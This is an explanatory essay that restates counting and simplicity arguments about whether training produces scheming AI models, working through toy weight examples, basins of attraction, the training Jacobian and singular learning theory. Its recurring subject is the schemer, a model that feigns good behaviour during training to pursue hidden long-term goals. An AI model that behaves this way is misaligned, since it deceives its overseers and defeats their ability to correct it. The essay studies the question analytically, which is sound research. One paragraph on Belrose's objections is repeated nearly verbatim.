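# Counting arguments about scheming, restated for the solutions training can reach from a given checkpoint

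## The counting argument and the case for starting from a checkpoint

A counting argument about AI training is an inference from "more models that fit the training data have property X" to "training will probably produce X". In AI safety, the most worrying such property is deception. A schemer, or deceptive solution, is a model that behaves well in training as a means to a goal its trainers did not intend. An aligned solution behaves well in training because it has the intended goal or dispositions. Both can score equally well on every training example, so the training data alone cannot explain why training would produce one rather than the other. Counting arguments try to predict the outcome from which kind of solution is more numerous.

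### Why the training data do not settle the weights

A neural network computes outputs from inputs using a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. The largest language models have roughly a trillion of them. The loss measures how far the network's outputs on the training data are from the desired ones. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, it takes a random batch of examples, computes which direction of change in each weight would reduce the loss on that batch, and shifts every weight slightly in that direction. A large training run may take a million steps.

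Developers usually train in stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The developer saves the resulting weights and trains further from there, often on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the network attempts tasks, and training aims to raise a reward score instead of lowering the loss. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights from which a further stage starts.

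Very different weights can fit the same data. Suppose a toy model has two weights and the output w₁x + w₂x², and its only training example is input 1 with desired output 1. Every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 has zero loss, but at input 2 such a pair gives 2 + 2w₂, which can be any number. A model with the output w₁w₂x also has infinitely many zero-loss pairs for this example, such as (2, ½) and (3, ⅓), but they all compute the same function, x. Real networks have vast amounts of both kinds of freedom, and much of the dispute over counting arguments is about whether to count functions, meaning rules from input to output, or the weights that implement them. Inductive bias is whatever makes training more likely to reach one solution than another when both fit the data.

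### The strict, the hazy and the simplicity argument

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins within an episode, a bounded stretch of activity. A model will do well if it wants exactly that, something very closely correlated with it, or the reward for its own sake. These goals are fairly specific, whereas a model that cares about what happens after the episode could have a much wider range of goals, such as paperclips, staples or happiness over all time. Any of these gives the model a reason to collect the coins, provided that playing along helps it pursue the goal later. So there are "more" schemers than non-schemers among the models that get high reward, and other things equal SGD should select a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument. It compares schemers with all non-schemers, including some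 that are not aligned, such as a model that wants reward for its own sake.

Carlsmith does not rely on the strict version, because it works only if SGD selects roughly uniformly at random from the high-reward models. He compares the problem to guessing where Bob had dinner. If there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that is good evidence that Bob ate Chinese food if he picked a restaurant at random, but much weaker evidence if he might prefer Mexican food. Similarly, schemers and non-schemers differ as classes, and SGD may be biased toward one class.

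A very large ratio of schemer goals to other goals also doesn't show that training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith gives an example with a ratio he says he made up, 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every other goal. If one step of gradient descent can halve the space of remaining goals, a hundred steps that favor non-schemers would cancel that ratio, and a large run has far more steps than that. But if schemers and non-schemers got the same reward and the inductive bias favored neither, no number of extra steps would separate them.

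Carlsmith is moved by a looser version, the hazy counting argument. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up a schemer and still get high reward, so without a strong additional reason to think training would avoid them, the possibility deserves substantive weight. He calls this version unprincipled and informal, and even wonders whether it feels compelling only because the people around him take scheming seriously. But the number of goals that could lead to scheming still matters to the argument. A model might also play along in training because it wants the lab's staff to get raises, but nobody gives that possibility much weight, since it depends on one peculiar goal.

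The simplicity argument also starts from the large number of goals that could lead a model to scheme. If nearly any long-term goal will do, training can settle on a very simple one, whereas an aligned model needs the specific goal its trainers intended, which may be complicated. If SGD favours simple solutions, it should then favour the schemer. Carlsmith complains that people who argue this way seldom define "simple". It could refer to the length of the program needed to express the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. He prefers to ask how many parameters (weights) the network uses for the algorithm. He also warns that using "simple" to mean merely "probable beforehand" makes the argument circular.

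The advantage looks tiny on the parameter reading. A model that performs well in training, schemer or not, must already understand concepts like honesty and reward, so an aligned goal needs extra parameters only to direct the model's efforts at one concept rather than another. Carlsmith supposes that the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts. Fifty bits are enough to give each its own label, so at one parameter per bit, a simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

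Whether using 50 fewer parameters matters much depends on how training favors simplicity. If simplicity helps only by freeing capacity to earn more reward, 50 spare parameters in a trillion make almost no difference. But if each extra bit halves the probability that training finds a solution, a 50-bit difference changes that probability by a factor of about 10¹⁵. The argument therefore needs an estimate of how much simplicity affects probability, and intuition about goals does not provide one.

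Carlsmith also points out that if SGD selected the simplest of all possible long-term goals, and that goal happened to be "maximise hydrogen", we should expect even a training run that was all about gold coins to produce schemers that aim to maximise hydrogen. He finds this hard to believe, partly because he doubts that we can ignore the path SGD takes.

### The parody about overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody of the argument. A network overfits when it does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A network must implement a fairly specific function to generalise, but it can overfit while doing almost anything on inputs it has not seen. So there are "more" overfitting models and, other things equal, SGD should select one.

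They quantify this with an experiment by Caballero and colleagues (2022), who trained a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 10,000² = 100 million possible inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 possible functions, a number with about 430 million digits. The training set had 992 problems. Fixing the answers to those 992 leaves 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) functions with perfect training accuracy, which is also a number with about 430 million digits. The network generalised, even though the share of these functions that get at least half of the unseen sums right is so small that standard high-precision software rounds it to zero.

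The parody also implies that wider networks, which can represent more functions, generalise worse, but in practice they usually generalise better. One cannot defend the count by supposing that networks cannot represent the bad functions, because researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit the training data and fail on everything else.

This is a good argument against the strict version. It shows that SGD can reliably produce models without property X even when almost all functions that fit the data have X. It is much weaker evidence about how often SGD produces schemers. A schemer also generalises, in the sense that it gets unseen sums right when right answers serve its purposes, so deep learning's success on test sets does not rule schemers out.

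Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which says to assign equal probability to every possible outcome when nothing favours one over another. The principle works for dice because people make them to land on each face equally often. But if we apply it to the angle at which a die comes to rest, it implies that dice should regularly end up balanced on a corner. It also gives every event a 50% probability if we apply it only to whether the event will happen.

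*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) applies Bertrand's paradox to this debate. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle depends on how the chord is chosen. Choosing its two endpoints at random gives 1/3. Choosing a random point along a radius and drawing the chord through it at right angles to the radius gives 1/2. Choosing the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle gives 1/4. A "random" chord therefore has no meaning until someone specifies how to choose it, and the same is true of a "random" goal or a "random" model.

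Belrose and Pope discuss a proposal by the philosopher Michael Huemer to restrict the principle of indifference to whatever explains the rest. A defender of the counting argument might then say that an AI's goal explains its behaviour, so we can spread probability evenly over goals but not over functions, and the parody would no longer work. Belrose and Pope reject the premise that a goal explains the behaviour. They expect networks to learn bundles of habits triggered by context, with "goal" as an observer's summary of the resulting behaviour, and they see no reason for SGD to build a separate compartment that could hold any goal.

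In the discussion under the essay, Carlsmith objected that they had offered nothing to replace the principle. If one of a thousand townspeople is the murderer and nobody knows more than that, it seems reasonable to spread suspicion widely, even though no one designed the town to work like a die. He has a point, but a person is a natural unit to count, and goals have no such unit. "Paperclips" and "paperclips made on a Tuesday" may be counted as one goal or two.

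Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously is 0.1% or less. The parody cannot justify a figure that low, because refuting an argument for a conclusion is not evidence that the conclusion is false. The figure has to rest on their brief remarks about inductive bias. One of these is that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, while a schemer must switch its behaviour on a subtle cue.

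### What should the count run over?

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher whose talks had helped popularise the counting argument, replied in the same discussion that one should count programs or sets of weights, not functions. He argued that counting this way defeats the parody but not the argument about schemers.

His model is a computer that reads an endless string of coin flips as its program. A program whose essential part is k bits long has probability 2⁻ᵏ, since the flips after the first k can come out any way. Suppose the training data lie on a straight line. A program that draws the line is short, while one that memorises the points needs a long essential part to list them. The memorising program can produce any output elsewhere, but that freedom does not make up for the length of the list. So this count correctly predicts generalisation.

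The calculation comes out differently for schemers. Suppose the simplest aligned goal takes *a* bits, and a deceptive model needs *l* bits to specify "pursue some long-term goal" and *b* more to specify which one. Hubinger grants, for the sake of argument, that *a* is smaller than *l* + *b*, which makes the aligned goal simpler than any particular deceptive one. But the model is a schemer whatever values the *b* bits take, so deceptive models have a total probability of 2⁻ˡ, compared with 2⁻ᵃ for the aligned one. Together they are more probable whenever *l* is smaller than *a*. If *a* = 30, *l* = 20 and *b* = 15, each schemer is 32 times less probable than the aligned model, but there are 32,768 of them, so together they are 1,024 times more probable.

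The example also shows that the counting and simplicity arguments are closely related. A shorter specification leaves more bits free, so more programs satisfy it. A later commenter on the essay called the two arguments sides of the same coin.

The argument depends on *l* being smaller than *a*, which Hubinger assumes. Another commenter noticed that it also assumes only one goal without long-term aims earns high reward. There might be many such goals that track the reward closely without being deceptive, in which case non-schemers would also have free bits. Hubinger agreed that his model left this out.

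Belrose had two answers. The first was that a measure giving short programs exponentially more weight contains a substantive assumption, so it is not indifferent. Hubinger replied that the weighting follows from fair coin flips. That is mathematically correct, but the assumption is now in the choice of what to flip coins for, which is Bertrand's problem again. Belrose's second answer, which I think is more damaging, was that SGD does not search over computer programs of varying length. Belrose saw no reason why conclusions about such programs should apply to neural networks.

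The reply defending the essay raised two objections. The first was that a measure giving short programs exponentially more weight is not indifferent, because it builds in a substantive assumption. Hubinger answered that the weighting follows from fair coin flips. That is mathematically correct, but it moves the assumption to the choice of what to flip coins for, which is Bertrand's problem again. The second objection is stronger. SGD adjusts a fixed list of weights and does not search over programs of varying length, so conclusions about such programs need not carry over to neural networks.

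The two sides were closer on what to count than their tone suggested. Hubinger wrote that he would happily run the count over the actual weights of neural networks, but that nobody understands that space well enough. A reply in the thread held that the correct version would weigh sets of weights by the distribution from which training really draws its starting weights. That version involves no indifference, and the reply's writer would no longer call it a counting argument. The label matters little, since Carlsmith had already noted that his "count" stands in for a measure, a rule that assigns sizes to regions of an infinite space.

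### Starting from a checkpoint

Random starting weights are the right place to begin when asking what pretraining will produce, but not when asking about later stages, which start from one checkpoint that the developer already has. People who worry about scheming mostly expect it to arise in these later stages. Hubinger thinks deception is unlikely in a model that has only been pretrained. Carlsmith estimates the probability of scheming for goal-directed models that have been trained further on varied tasks with many steps.

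A run that starts at a checkpoint also has a limited number of steps, and each step moves the weights only a little. Many sets of weights that would fit the new data are too far away for the run to reach, and others are nearby but in directions it never takes. Schemers among these sets of weights add to the global count but have no bearing on what this run will produce. The relevant solutions are the reachable ones, meaning those where the actual training procedure, started at this checkpoint, has a real chance of ending.

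The choice of which population of networks to count can affect the result more than anything else. A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* put the chance that a superintelligent network would be friendly at one in 10^9999 if it were random, roughly 20% if it were built from a pretrained model, and perhaps 50% after further training. The commenter said these were the first numbers that came to mind, and they illustrate only how much the original estimate may change once the starting point is specified.

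Counting only the solutions training can reach from a checkpoint also does not favour either side in advance. A model that has learned from human writing already has concepts of honesty and helpfulness, as well as of deceit and passing tests. Which of these further training can more easily turn into a lasting disposition depends on the checkpoint and the training procedure.

The premise of a local counting argument would be that the deceptive solutions a run can reach from its checkpoint together take up more space, by some stated measure, than the aligned solutions it can reach. The conclusion would be that the run will probably end in a deceptive solution. The premise of a local simplicity argument would be that, given what the checkpoint already contains, some reachable deceptive solution is simpler than any reachable aligned one. The conclusion would be that training will probably favour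 that deceptive solution.

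## What is being counted once the starting point is fixed

If a computer repeats a training run with the same starting weights, the same data in the same order and the same random numbers, it will finish with the same weights every time. Such a run has only one outcome, so its probability of producing a schemer is either 0 or 1. Anyone who gives a probability between 0 and 1 has to say what could have been different about the run. This applies when people use local counting arguments to conclude that a run will "probably" end in a deceptive solution.

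### Where the probability comes from

Once the checkpoint is fixed, part of what is being counted is noise in training. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) describes training as a map from the current weights and some random inputs to new weights. These inputs include which examples land in which batch, random alterations to the training data, and small hardware differences that make the same sum give slightly different results each time. Reinforcement learning adds another source of noise, because the network samples its attempts from its own output probabilities and those attempts become the data for the next update. One lucky attempt early on can therefore change everything the network later learns from.

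Some uncertainty would remain even if training had no noise. Someone predicting today whether next year's model will scheme doesn't know which tasks, reward or learning rate its developer will choose, and has to average over the possibilities. Even if every choice and random number were known, nobody could work out the result without doing the run. A person might then assign a 10% probability to the run producing a schemer, just as they might assign 10% to the trillionth digit of pi being a 7.

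If a 10% probability of scheming comes from data order, about one repeated run in ten will produce a schemer, and a developer who could recognise schemers could throw that run away and try again. If it comes only from ignorance, either all the repeats will produce schemers or none will. Repeated runs can measure only the first kind of probability, so people tend to fall back on the principle of indifference to estimate the second.

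### Three things to measure

The most direct thing to count is the *end-point distribution*, which is how often training ends in each kind of solution when we repeat the run many times from the same checkpoint, with the same training procedure but fresh randomness. The conclusion of a local counting argument is a claim about this distribution.

To measure the *basin share*, we vary the starting weights instead. We draw them from a reference measure, which is a probability distribution over weights, such as a narrow Gaussian centred on the checkpoint. We then train from each start with the same data order. The basin share is the fraction of starts that end in a deceptive solution. The set of starts that lead to a given solution is its basin of attraction. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) used this idea to explain why networks trained from random weights generalise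 well. It argued that nearly every random start lies in the basin of a solution that does.

The *volume share* is the fraction of weights that are deceptive among those drawn from the same reference measure that already have low loss on the new data, without any training.

### A case with two weights

The previous section's toy model, with output w₁x + w₂x², is enough to tell these apart. Its squared error on its one training example is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², which is zero all along the line w₁ + w₂ = 1. A solution is in class A if w₁ is larger than w₂, and in class B otherwise. Both classes fit the training example exactly, but on input 2, class A solutions give less than 3 and class B solutions give 3 or more.

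Let the checkpoint be (0.3, 0.1). The slope of the loss is 2(w₁ + w₂ − 1) for both weights, so gradient descent changes them by the same amount and w₁ − w₂ stays at 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step adds 0.12 to each weight and the second adds 0.072. The steps keep shrinking, and the run converges to (0.6, 0.4), which is class A.

A global count that treats the two weights alike, for example by using a Gaussian centred on zero, assigns class A a probability of one half. But every training run from this checkpoint ends in class A, because the one training example always pushes both weights equally.

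The basin share depends on how widely the starts are spread. If each weight gets independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 92% of the starts lead to class A. With a standard deviation of 0.05 the figure is 99.8%, and with 1 it is 56%, close to the global share of one half. A claim about starts "near the checkpoint" therefore needs to specify the width of the spread. The sensible width matches how far the run's own randomness scatters the weights.

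The volume share exactly equals the basin share here. This is specific to the example, because the low-loss valley is straight and equally wide everywhere, and training approaches it at right angles.

### When volumes and basins disagree

Basin share and volume share can differ even with only one weight. Suppose the loss has two valleys separated by a ridge at 0, and the starts are spread evenly from −2 to 2. Training from any start leads to the valley on the same side of the ridge, so each valley has a basin share of 50%. If the low-loss floor is 0.02 wide on the left and 0.2 wide on the right, the right valley has a volume share of 91%.

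*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) expresses the probability of ending in a region as the product of the region's size under the starting distribution and the average density of training's end points there, relative to that distribution. In the example, the left floor has 0.5% of the starting distribution and a relative density of 100, while the right floor has 5% and a relative density of 10, so training has a 50% chance of ending in each. Under the volume hypothesis, the probability that training ends in a low-loss region is roughly proportional to the region's volume. In one version the paper proposes, the ratio of volumes between two low-loss regions matters more than the ratio of densities. That isn't true of the two valleys, where the volumes and the densities both differ by a factor of 10, in opposite directions.

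People mostly estimate volumes anyway, because doing so takes little compute. As *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out, the standard method only requires changing the weights a little and measuring the loss again. Finding out which basin a starting point belongs to requires training from it to the end. Physicists have the same problem. *Structural analysis of high-dimensional basins of attraction* (2016) notes that every test of whether a point belongs to a basin takes a full energy minimisation.

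The huge number of weights does not itself increase the number of runs needed to estimate how often each outcome occurs. Zhang and Strogatz (2021) observe in *Basins with Tentacles* that the error of repeated sampling depends on the probability and the number of samples, not on the dimension. If half of all runs end in class A, a hundred runs will measure that share with a standard error of five percentage points, whether the network has two weights or a trillion. Rare outcomes are harder to measure. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of runs produce a schemer, a developer would need a reliable way to recognise schemers and about 300 runs that produced none. The 2017 work on random starts used six runs per setting. Six successes out of six are compatible, at the same confidence, with a failure rate as high as 39%.

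Estimating a basin's size from its width close to the solution can give a far too small answer. Zhang and Strogatz studied a ring of 83 oscillators, each of which adjusts its rhythm towards those of its two neighbours. The ring can settle into many different stable patterns. Earlier researchers had inferred the size of each pattern's basin from how far one can move from the pattern before leaving the basin. Boxes built from these distances fill at most 10⁻³⁴ of the space, although the real basins fill practically all of it. Almost all of a basin lies in long "tentacles" far from the pattern it leads to.

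Groisman (2026), in *The tentacles landscape*, proved that this picture holds for a closely related ring. The number of full turns the rhythms make around the ring stays constant, so the starting point determines the outcome, as w₁ − w₂ does in the toy case. Neither result is about neural networks, and both draw starting points from the whole space rather than from around one point. Still, they are a reason not to judge the size of a basin from the region near its solution.

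Groisman also mentions work by Suryadevara and colleagues, who found that common optimisation methods assign starting points to the wrong basins in systems of packed spheres. This is an error in physics because the real motion defines the basins. In AI training, the optimiser's steps are the real motion, so changing the optimiser or learning rate can change the basin share without changing the volume share.

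### How close the basin share comes

The randomness in an ordinary run doesn't change the starting weights, but after a few steps it has much the same effect. By then, different batches have moved different runs to slightly different points around the checkpoint, and each run continues as if it had started there.

Kwok and colleagues tested this experimentally. They copied a network partway through training, nudged the weights of one copy, and trained both copies on identical batches in identical order. Then they measured the loss along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. A hump in the loss means the copies ended in separate low-loss regions. For an image classifier with random starting weights, nudging a single weight at the very beginning was enough to produce a hump. The same nudges had much less effect once the run was 0.5% complete, and networks that start from pretrained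 weights are usually far more stable still.

Some of the nudges imitated one extra training step, and others were Gaussian noise of the same overall size, which the networks tolerated better. A basin share calculated from Gaussian noise that is equally strong in every direction may therefore understate how much real runs vary, because training noise is stronger in particular directions. A hump also doesn't show that the two copies are different kinds of solution, since both might be aligned or both might be schemers.

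### The training Jacobian

Scherlis and Belrose suggest a way to estimate the basin share without thousands of runs. They propose using the training Jacobian, which they introduced in an earlier paper, to estimate the measure of starts that lead to a given behaviour. They expect this measure to correspond almost exactly to the probability that SGD produces that behaviour.

The training Jacobian is a matrix J with a row for each final weight and a column for each initial weight. Each entry is the rate at which one final weight changes with one initial weight. If the starting point moves by a small amount δ, the end point moves by approximately Jδ. A small ball of starting points therefore becomes an ellipsoid of end points, and the singular values of J are the factors by which training stretches or squeezes the ball along each axis. Their product is the factor by which the ball's volume changes.

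If training shrinks volumes a thousandfold around a run, a small region at the end of that run comes from a starting region a thousand times as large. Dividing the volume of the solution's region by the product of the singular values therefore estimates the volume of its basin, the set of starting points that lead there.

In the toy case, the singular value for moving both weights together falls towards 0 as training continues, because every starting point ends up on the line. The singular value for raising one weight while lowering the other is exactly 1, because training never moves the weights in that direction. Their position along that direction determines whether the solution is in class A or class B.

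Something similar happens in a tiny real network. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, computed the full Jacobian for a digit classifier with 4,810 weights. About 3,000 of the singular values were extremely close to 1, so training left nudges to the starting weights in those directions practically unchanged. Changing the trained weights in the same directions had almost no effect on the network's predictions for ordinary test digits, but a much larger effect on its predictions for white noise or digits with inverted colours.

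Training on a dataset can therefore leave the parameters unchanged along many directions that don't affect the output on similar data but do affect it elsewhere. A schemer and an aligned model would also differ mainly on inputs unlike the training data, so training could leave part of the difference between them as it was at the checkpoint. This is a conjecture, since white noise is very different from a situation that would tempt a schemer, and the digit classifier started from random weights rather than a trained checkpoint.

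The method would be hard to use on a language model. The straight-line approximation held for nudges of length 1,000 along a typical untouched direction, but along the most stretched direction it failed somewhere between 0.1 and 1. For a network with 61,706 weights, the Jacobian has 3.8 billion entries, and computing its singular values alone took hundreds of CPU-days. With a trillion weights it would have 10²⁴ entries, too many to write down, though Belrose and Scherlis suggest randomised approximations for larger networks. The Jacobian also describes only the surroundings of one run, so if that run ends in an aligned solution, it contains no information about the size of a deceptive basin elsewhere.

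### Close to the solution or close to the checkpoint

"Local" has two meanings in this literature that are easily confused. Scherlis and Belrose use "local volume" for the size of the region around a trained network in which its behaviour stays nearly the same, so their volume is local to the solution. They measure the region under either a uniform distribution or the Gaussian used to initialise the weights, and neither involves a pretrained checkpoint. The local learning coefficient is also local to the solution. It is an exponent that describes how fast the low-loss volume around a solution shrinks as the loss tolerance tightens.

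The repaired counting argument also needs solutions to be local to the *checkpoint*. In the toy case, (0.6, 0.4) and (3.6, −2.6) are both class A, and equally large patches of low-loss weights surround them. We can't tell from the patches alone which solution a run from (0.3, 0.1) will reach. A Gaussian centred on that checkpoint, with standard deviation 1, assigns about 8,100 times more probability to a small patch around the nearer solution than to a patch of the same size around the farther one. So a solution may have a large local volume in the first sense and still be much too far away for the run to reach.

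### Does common mean near?

*Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018) proves that, under certain assumptions about the region around the starting weights, gradient descent takes a nearly direct path to approximately the closest of the best solutions. The toy run does this, since (0.6, 0.4) is the point on the line closest to (0.3, 0.1). Later training of a large model may not satisfy the assumptions. If it did, a forecaster would want to know which kind of solution is closest to the checkpoint.

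People worried about scheming had asked a version of this question without using geometry. *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, a part of Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs*, sets out the "nearest max-reward goal" argument. In this argument, a model at some point becomes situationally aware, meaning it understands that it is a model in training and how that training works. Its goal by then is probably a rough proxy that earns less than the maximum reward. The model already knows enough to play along with training, but it needs a reason to do so. SGD's easiest way to maximize reward may then be to give the model a goal that provides that reason, which would make it a schemer.

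Carlsmith's main reason why that should be the easiest way is that goals of this kind are so common that one of them is probably close to wherever the model happens to be. A model that wants gold coins within the episode is close to one that wants gold coins over all time. A model that wants to solve a maths problem, with no time limit on that goal, might only have to become less tolerant of error to want the world's computers to check its answer.

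He also sees reasons for doubt. SGD moves in small steps, each of which has to raise the reward, and it isn't clear that caring about a *slightly* longer future raises it at all. Non-schemer goals also have an advantage because earlier training has been pulling the model towards them. If the model has learned to pursue round gold things when its trainers meant gold coins, correcting that mistake looks at least as easy as removing the goal's time limit. And if the model is a collection of entangled habits aimed at the current episode, with no separate component for a goal, SGD would have to redirect all of those habits.

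Carlsmith returns to the example of Bob and the restaurants to explain why the number of options of each kind might still determine the outcome. Suppose there are ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones within ten miles of Bob's house. Any particular Mexican restaurant may be about as close as any particular Chinese one, but the nearest restaurant is probably Chinese.

If all 110 distances are independent draws from one distribution, the probability that the nearest restaurant is Chinese is 100/110, or 91%. If the Chinese restaurants are instead all in one food court, whose distance is a single draw from that distribution, they count as one restaurant and the probability drops to 1/11, or 9%. Carlsmith raises this problem in a footnote. A model that cares only about the current episode has to extend its time horizon to acquire *any* schemer-like goal, so the distances to all such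 goals may be correlated.

A minimum distance shared by all the Chinese restaurants can weaken the argument more than clustering does. Suppose no Chinese restaurant is within a mile of Bob, and each of the ten Mexican restaurants is independently placed at a random distance from zero to ten miles, with all distances equally likely. There is a 65% chance that at least one Mexican restaurant is within a mile, in which case the nearest restaurant is Mexican even if there are a million Chinese restaurants farther away.

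Weights have many more dimensions than a map, so the answer is extremely sensitive to small differences in distance. Suppose solutions are scattered evenly through a space of 1,000 dimensions, with a hundred schemers for every non-schemer. The number of solutions within a distance r grows as r¹⁰⁰⁰. If every schemer were 1% farther away, the number of schemers within a given distance would fall by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. The odds that the nearest solution is a schemer would go from 100 to 1 in favour to about 210 to 1 against. Putting schemers 7.2% farther away would cancel even the ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ that Carlsmith made up for the strict counting argument. The same arithmetic would favour schemers if they were slightly closer.

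So we can infer that the more common kind of solution is nearer only if both kinds are scattered around the checkpoint in much the same way, and Carlsmith's own doubts are reasons to think they are not. He also uses "near" as a stand-in for whatever change SGD will in fact make. On that definition, "the nearest high-reward model is a schemer" already means that SGD will produce a schemer, so it can't be evidence that SGD will do so. A useful version of the argument needs a distance that somebody could measure before the run, such as the change in the weights.

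### Path-dependence

How much this matters depends on how strongly the starting point determines the final model. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) distinguishes high from low path-dependence. If path-dependence is high, training runs can converge to very different models depending on the route each takes, so a forecaster has to ask which steps come first and how much reward each brings. If it is low, similar training processes all converge on essentially the same simple solution, whatever happened early on.

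As evidence for high path-dependence, he cited repeated fine-tuning runs that generalised differently, and reinforcement learning set-ups that sometimes learn a task and sometimes fail when only the randomness differs. As evidence for low path-dependence, he cited grokking, in which a network seems to make no progress on an arithmetic task for a long time and then converges on the exact algorithm. He also cited evidence that SGD finds solutions with probabilities similar to those of sampling random weights and keeping the ones that perform well. He leaned slightly towards low path-dependence, and regarded high and low as ends of a continuum.

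Hubinger argues that deception is a danger whether path dependence is high or low. His argument for the high case resembles the nearest-goal argument. He says that each correction to a nearly right goal earns less extra reward than the one before, so training takes a long time to reach an aligned model, whereas a model that already understands training can become deceptive and skip the remaining corrections. Carlsmith replies that this doesn't explain why SGD couldn't also skip them by going directly to a non-schemer goal that earns full reward.

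Suppose we add to the toy case a very weak penalty proportional to 2w₁² + w₂², which penalizes large weights, and w₁ more heavily than w₂. The run from (0.3, 0.1) still moves first to near (0.6, 0.4), in class A, but then it moves slowly along the valley and settles near (⅓, ⅔), in class B. Runs from any other start settle there too. The checkpoint therefore determines the class if the developer stops early, but if training continues for long enough, the penalty determines it regardless of the checkpoint. The end-point distribution is thus specific to a training procedure, including its length.

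Without the penalty, every repeat from (0.3, 0.1) ends in class A and every repeat from (0.1, 0.3) ends in class B. An experimenter who saw a hundred identical results from the first checkpoint alone might mistake them for low path-dependence. Agreement among runs from one checkpoint shows that the noise within a run matters little, but finding out whether the starting point matters requires runs from different checkpoints.

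## How the size of a solution's neighbourhood is defined

The two valleys in the previous section had flat floors with sharp edges, so each had a definite width. The loss around a real trained network rises gradually, so the size of the low-loss region depends on how much extra loss we tolerate. Some researchers fix a tolerance and measure the region's volume. Others measure only how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance goes to zero. The two methods can rank the same solutions differently.

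### How fast the low-loss volume shrinks

Let w* be a set of weights such that no nearby set has lower loss. For a tolerance ε, the low-loss volume V(ε) is the volume of nearby weights whose loss exceeds that of w* by less than ε.

If there is one weight and the loss is w², the loss stays below ε while w is between −√ε and √ε, so V(ε) = 2√ε. With two weights and the loss w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of radius √ε and area πε. Each further weight contributes another factor of √ε, so with d weights V(ε) is proportional to ε^(d/2). Steeper sides make the region narrower by the same factor at every tolerance, which changes the constant in front of ε^(d/2) but not the exponent. For example, the loss 100w² gives a region a tenth as wide as w² does.

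This law holds for regular models, in which every small change to the weights changes the output probabilities. Neural networks are singular, meaning that some changes to their weights leave those probabilities unchanged. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, illustrate this with the loss w₁²w₂⁴, which is zero along both axes. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area with loss below ε is 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). For small ε the first term dominates, so the exponent is 1/4, compared with 1 for the disc. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the region around the axes fills 19% of the square and the disc fills 0.008%. Making the tolerance 10,000 times smaller shrinks the disc 10,000-fold but the region around the axes slightly less than tenfold.

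The mathematician Sumio Watanabe found the general law V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1) for small ε. The exponent λ around a particular solution is called that solution's local learning coefficient, or LLC. The multiplicity m is a whole number, and the logarithmic factor disappears when m = 1.

To calculate λ, we look for coordinates in which the loss is a product of powers. If the loss varies as u^(2k) along a coordinate u, and the volume element varies as u^h, that coordinate gives the exponent (h + 1)/(2k). The smallest of these exponents is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that tie for it. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is already a product, and its coordinates give 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4. In polar coordinates, the loss w₁² + w₂² becomes r². A thin ring of radius r has an area proportional to r, so h = 1 and λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

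Suitable coordinates always exist if the loss is smooth enough, but finding them is hard. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician who applies Watanabe's work to deep learning, recalls that the field used to advance one model at a time, with a PhD student calculating λ for each. He also explains that when the loss is a sum of squares, λ is half the number of squares. Each direction that the data constrain therefore adds one half to λ, while unconstrained directions add nothing.

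In the earlier toy case, the loss was (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², a single squared term in two weights. Every solution on the line therefore has an LLC of 1/2, whether it belongs to class A or class B.

Lau and colleagues explain λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error. Locating a region inside a larger one takes one bit for each time the larger one must be halved to reach the region's size. For w₁² + w₂², halving the tolerance halves the area, which takes one more bit. For w₁²w₂⁴, it takes a quarter of a bit. In a regular model with a trillion weights, each halving of the tolerance would need half a trillion bits. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) points out that singular models can be far more compressible than their number of weights suggests, because λ is below d/2.

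A lower LLC means a simpler solution only in the sense that this particular network can represent it with less precision. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight whose output is w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ returns its input and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 0 the output hardly changes as w changes, so the lookup table has an LLC of 1/16. Near w = 1 the output changes quickly, and f₁ has an LLC of 1/2. By this measure, the random table is the simpler solution. They admit that the example is contrived and suspect that the weights of real networks behave more like source code. Still, anyone arguing that schemers have simpler goals can't assume that a goal with a short description in English also has a low LLC.

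### Watanabe's free energy formula

The LLC matters in Watanabe's theory because it helps determine where an idealised Bayesian learner puts its probability. The learner begins with a reference measure over weights, called the prior. After seeing n examples it multiplies the density at each set of weights w by e^(−nL(w)), where L(w) is the average loss per example. Adding up the result over a region gives the region's posterior weight before normalisation. The free energy F is minus the natural logarithm of that weight, so lower free energy means more probability. For a region around one solution, the formula is

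F ≈ n·L + λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n + constant.

The term n·L is the total loss on all n examples at the best point in the region. It grows fastest as n increases, so with enough data the learner selects whichever region fits better.

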